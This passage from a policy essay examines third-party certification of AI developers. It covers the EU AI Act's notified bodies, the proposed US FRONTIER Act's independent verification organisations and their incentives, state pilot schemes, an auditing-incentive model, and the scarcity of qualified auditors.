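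Annex VII also relies heavily on the company's own evidence. The notified body starts with the company's documentation and has to run its own tests only if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It gets access to the model itself only when it has tried every other reasonable means of checking. It has to carry out periodic audits, but the annex doesn't mention surprise visits. That is uncomfortably close to how TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP. (Medical devices that contain AI remain subject to the medical rule on surprise visits.)

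The notified body that certifies a system also assesses any later change that could affect compliance. This saves work because the body already knows the system. But if it misunderstood something in the first assessment, it may repeat the mistake in later ones.

The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments have made compliance harder than expected.

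Even then, few standalone systems will have an outside certifier, because the Act lets most companies assess themselves. The main exception is some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. An agent that quotes prices for metal brackets would not normally count as high-risk.

The July regulation eases some of the shortage of AI certifiers by letting certifiers from other fields assess AI. A notified body for medical devices may assess the AI inside them if its existing approval covered certain requirements, such as independence and competence. It has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The regulation also makes the European Commission responsible for assessing some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This prevents those companies from choosing a lenient certifier, but it also means that no second certifier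 assesses their systems.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Department of Commerce license certifiers called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO would inspect a developer of AI models instead of individual agents. Many agents run on models from the same few developers, so a fault that one IVO missed could affect thousands of agents from otherwise unconnected suppliers.

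Only the largest developers would need an IVO, meaning those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each must retain one IVO. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the developer chooses which one.

The IVO judges whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Such a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether they do, and developers gain most from shopping for a favourable opinion where honest certifiers disagree most.

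The inspection would work like this:

1. The IVO gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. Its report must describe any important limits on what it could see.
2. At least every six months, it sends the report to the developer and the government at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any faults. The IVO then has seven days to state whether those plans are adequate.
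4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO later finds that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it has seven days to report this. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO has to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend it.

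Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a good rule, because the developer can't withhold a bad report or get the IVO to soften it before the government sees it. The developer and the IVO could still negotiate over a draft, since the bill doesn't forbid them from discussing the findings before the report is sent.

### What the bill adds to a single opinion

A second opinion is most likely to come from a provision that lets the government order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". But the provision doesn't require a different IVO, and an IVO that repeats its own tests will probably repeat its mistakes. The government would do better to choose another IVO and have it design its own tests before reading the first report.

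The largest developers must also hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. This audit can't replace the IVO's assessment, because a developer can fully follow an inadequate framework. The IVO also has to determine whether the developer follows the framework, so there would be two opinions on that question if the auditor and the IVO were different firms, which these provisions don't require.

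The bill forbids developers from making this auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, but for IVOs it leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that Commerce would write later.

| Provision | Does it add an independent opinion? |
|---|---|
| Each of the largest developers retains one IVO | No |
| Reports go to government and developer together | No, but it makes a bad result harder to hide |
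| Government can order another assessment | Yes, if a different IVO does its own tests |
| Annual audit of compliance with the framework | Partly, if a different firm does it |
| IVOs may hire specialist subcontractors | No, and two IVOs might hire the same one |
| Commerce can revoke an IVO's licence | No |
| Government Accountability Office reports on the market | No, but it could reveal a shortage of IVOs |

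Each applicant for a licence has to propose its own tests and methods, so IVOs could end up with different blind spots. A relying party would want that variety in a panel, but each developer needs only one IVO, so the public would be exposed to the blind spots of whichever one the developer chose.

### Losing a licence

Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't implement it. This exception is fair to a careful IVO, but it may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by reporting every fault they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

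An IVO would weigh the threat of losing its licence against the risk of losing customers. Probably fewer than ten developers would need an IVO, so suppose one IVO has two of them as clients and earns a profit of $5 million a year. If it discounts future profits at 10%, its licence is worth $50 million and each client is worth $25 million. If leniency carries a 5% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so being strict is more profitable only if it has less than a 10% chance of driving a client away.

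Revocation would also be awkward if there were only a few IVOs. When browser makers expelled a certificate authority, its customers could move to many others. If Commerce expelled one of three IVOs, the remaining two might not have enough staff to take over its clients, so officials would be tempted to give a bad IVO another chance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. Congress would then at least know if there were too few IVOs for Commerce to expel one.

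Victims could do little to punish a careless IVO. The bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. People could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. A company that lost $2 billion would have no claim, even if the IVO had lied. The women who sued TÜV Rheinland for negligence in France would have no case under this rule.

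There is a reasonable argument for some immunity. An IVO with $20 million in assets can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so a lawsuit that large deters it no more than one for $20 million would, and the risk of such a lawsuit might keep careful firms out of the business. But the bill protects rich IVOs as much as poor ones. A limit on damages would keep more of the deterrent than near-total immunity does.

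### Where the laws stand

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House received it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 and referred it to two committees, with no further action by early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

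Some states have acted on their own. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme this spring. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation, but it failed this session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

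Five independent verification organisations (IVOs) give Connecticut at most five separate opinions on any product. If each IVO independently approved 10% of bad products, a company that could apply to all five and use any approval would get a bad product certified 41% of the time, so the state should make companies disclose every application. Offering legal protection to certified companies also invites adverse selection, because the companies that most expect lawsuits have the most to gain from a certificate. TRUSTe's privacy seal also suffered from adverse selection. The federal bill avoids the problem by making verification compulsory.

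King notes that the federal bill would override new state laws on auditing and verifying frontier developers. This would spare developers contradictory requirements, but it would also remove a possible second check, since a state scheme can catch faults that a federally licensed IVO misses.

### A race to the top?

The idea behind these laws comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. As King describes these markets, government sets the goals, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to reach them. The essay in AI Frontiers gives the usual reasons for this approach, which are that officials understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private certifiers can stay closer to the technology, and competition is supposed to maintain their quality.

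Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for such a market, in which different organisations build AI, test it and set the standards. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported California's bill, is funded by philanthropists and doesn't take corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial interest in lenient certifiers.

A handout on the Minnesota legislature's website, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, predicts a "Race to the Top" in which companies with safer products would earn a seal and customers would prefer them. This race is between AI companies, whereas the usual worry about a race to the bottom concerns certifiers. Both could happen at once. If certifiers lower their standards to attract AI companies, a company can gain the competitive advantage of a seal by choosing the most lenient certifier.

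The plan in the handout would make this more likely in two ways. First, government would set broad goals, but each IVO would write its own technical criteria and test companies against them. Customers would therefore struggle to tell which seal was strictest. Second, states would recognise each other's standards, as they do with driving licences. This would save companies a lot of repeated work, but it would also turn the country into a 1-of-n system, in which a company could get its seal from the most lenient IVO in the most lenient state.

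King expects competition to reward excellence because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. King is surely right about speed and price, but a certifier can become faster and cheaper by doing fewer tests. Developers might also care about competence if their customers or insurers did, just as the better insurance companies sought ratings from S&P. Otherwise, only the threat of losing its licence would push an IVO to be rigorous, and King relies on that threat too.

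The essay in AI Frontiers objects to letting developers choose and pay their certifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers put their own money behind their judgement of the risk. This is an improvement for losses that an insurer would have to pay, but it works less well for disasters that cost more than the insurer has. An insurer with $2 billion can't lose more than that, whether the damage is $3 billion or $300 billion. Several insurers could share the risk, but in large contracts the others often follow the terms of one lead insurer, which would leave only one judgement of the risk.

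Competition may also leave certifiers with less qualified auditors. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) worry mainly about the organisations that train and credential AI auditors. If these organisations compete on price and speed, they may lower their requirements, and certifiers that seem independent might then hire people with the same inadequate training. Faveri and colleagues want governments to set a minimum standard for auditors, which would limit how far quality could fall.

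Government could also do the most important tests itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine high-risk industries organise audits. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could check governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access.

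Stein and colleagues expect auditors that companies choose to be lenient so that the companies will hire them again. Their comparison of industries can't confirm this, because it describes how audits are arranged but doesn't measure how well they work. They cite stronger evidence from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues (2013) had auditors of industrial plants assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and sent others to recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

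### Paying auditors when nobody misbehaves

Even if government pays the auditors, it has to decide what to pay them for. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies this question with a model in which 50 AI companies, checked by 50 auditors, race to bring a product to market. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster. Each auditor can do good or bad work. Good work costs an auditor one unit and catches 60% of unsafe companies in the main example, while bad work catches none. The government can't tell good work from bad, but companies can see the quality of their auditor before deciding whether to be safe.

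The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Or it could pay every auditor and take the money back if it later finds that the auditor missed something. Suppose companies behave safely only when their auditor is good, and the payment is 1.2 units:

| | Companies' response | Auditor's profit with a bounty | Auditor's profit with a payment it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
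| **Good auditor** | Safe | −1 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 |
| **Bad auditor** | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |

If auditors are paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a good auditor deters unsafe behaviour, so it has nobody to catch and makes a loss. A bad auditor also catches nobody but has no extra costs. Auditors copy peers who earn more, so good auditing disappears and companies become unsafe again. If auditors instead receive a payment they can lose, the good auditor earns 0.2 and the bad one has to return its payment.

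In the simulations, the risk of losing a payment led many auditors to do good work, and fewer companies neglected safety. But if companies behave safely whoever inspects them, a bad auditor also keeps its payment and earns more than a good one. Auditors then become careless, and eventually some company takes advantage. Where the real risk was low, good auditors also slowed companies down more than was worthwhile.

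The threat to revoke an IVO's licence works somewhat like the payment in this model, except that the IVO would lose future fees from developers instead of money from the government. Both depend on the government finding out what the auditor missed. The model also matches companies with auditors, so it leaves out the shopping for auditors that the FRONTIER Act would allow. Paying auditors had a weaker effect when Bova and colleagues reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to about 10, which is discouraging because the Act would probably apply to fewer than ten developers. Reducing the number of auditors to about 10 made no difference.

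Bounties look more promising if someone deliberately plants faults. In the model, bounties fail because good auditing leaves no unsafe companies to catch, but planting faulty agents would ensure there was always something to catch, however well everyone else behaved. Testing IVOs this way would be much harder because nobody can build a fake AI company worth billions of dollars, though a developer could agree to hide a few faults in its own records and systems.

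### Too few people with access

Requiring three certifiers is useful only if three can do the job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of leading AI companies still rely on public information and publicly available products. Inspectors who get deeper access usually need an individual contract with the developer, which can influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. Even so, ten reports based on the same public documents provide less assurance than ten separate inspections.

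Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires auditors to have access to more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody did at PIP. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

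Qualified AI auditors are also scarce. Faveri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that demand for them far exceeded supply. Stein and colleagues estimated that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees. Suppose a country has 60 people who can properly inspect a leading developer, and each inspection takes ten of them full-time. Inspecting six developers at once would occupy all 60 and leave nobody to give a second opinion. Licensing more IVOs would only divide the same 60 people among more employers.

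Demanding too many opinions too soon could therefore make each of them worse and increase the risk of leaks. If each inspection team has an independent 1% chance of leaking a developer's secrets, three teams have about a 3% chance. This gives developers a legitimate reason to limit access, though they can also use it as an excuse to avoid inspection.

Several certifiers could share some of the cost of access without sharing their conclusions. For example, a developer might set up one secure room where each certifier's team uses the same protected computers at a different time. The teams would still depend on the developer to load the real model and genuine logs onto those computers, so at least one team should also test the product that ordinary customers use. If there are too few inspectors to check every developer twice, the government could pick one or two developers at random each year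 and send them another team.
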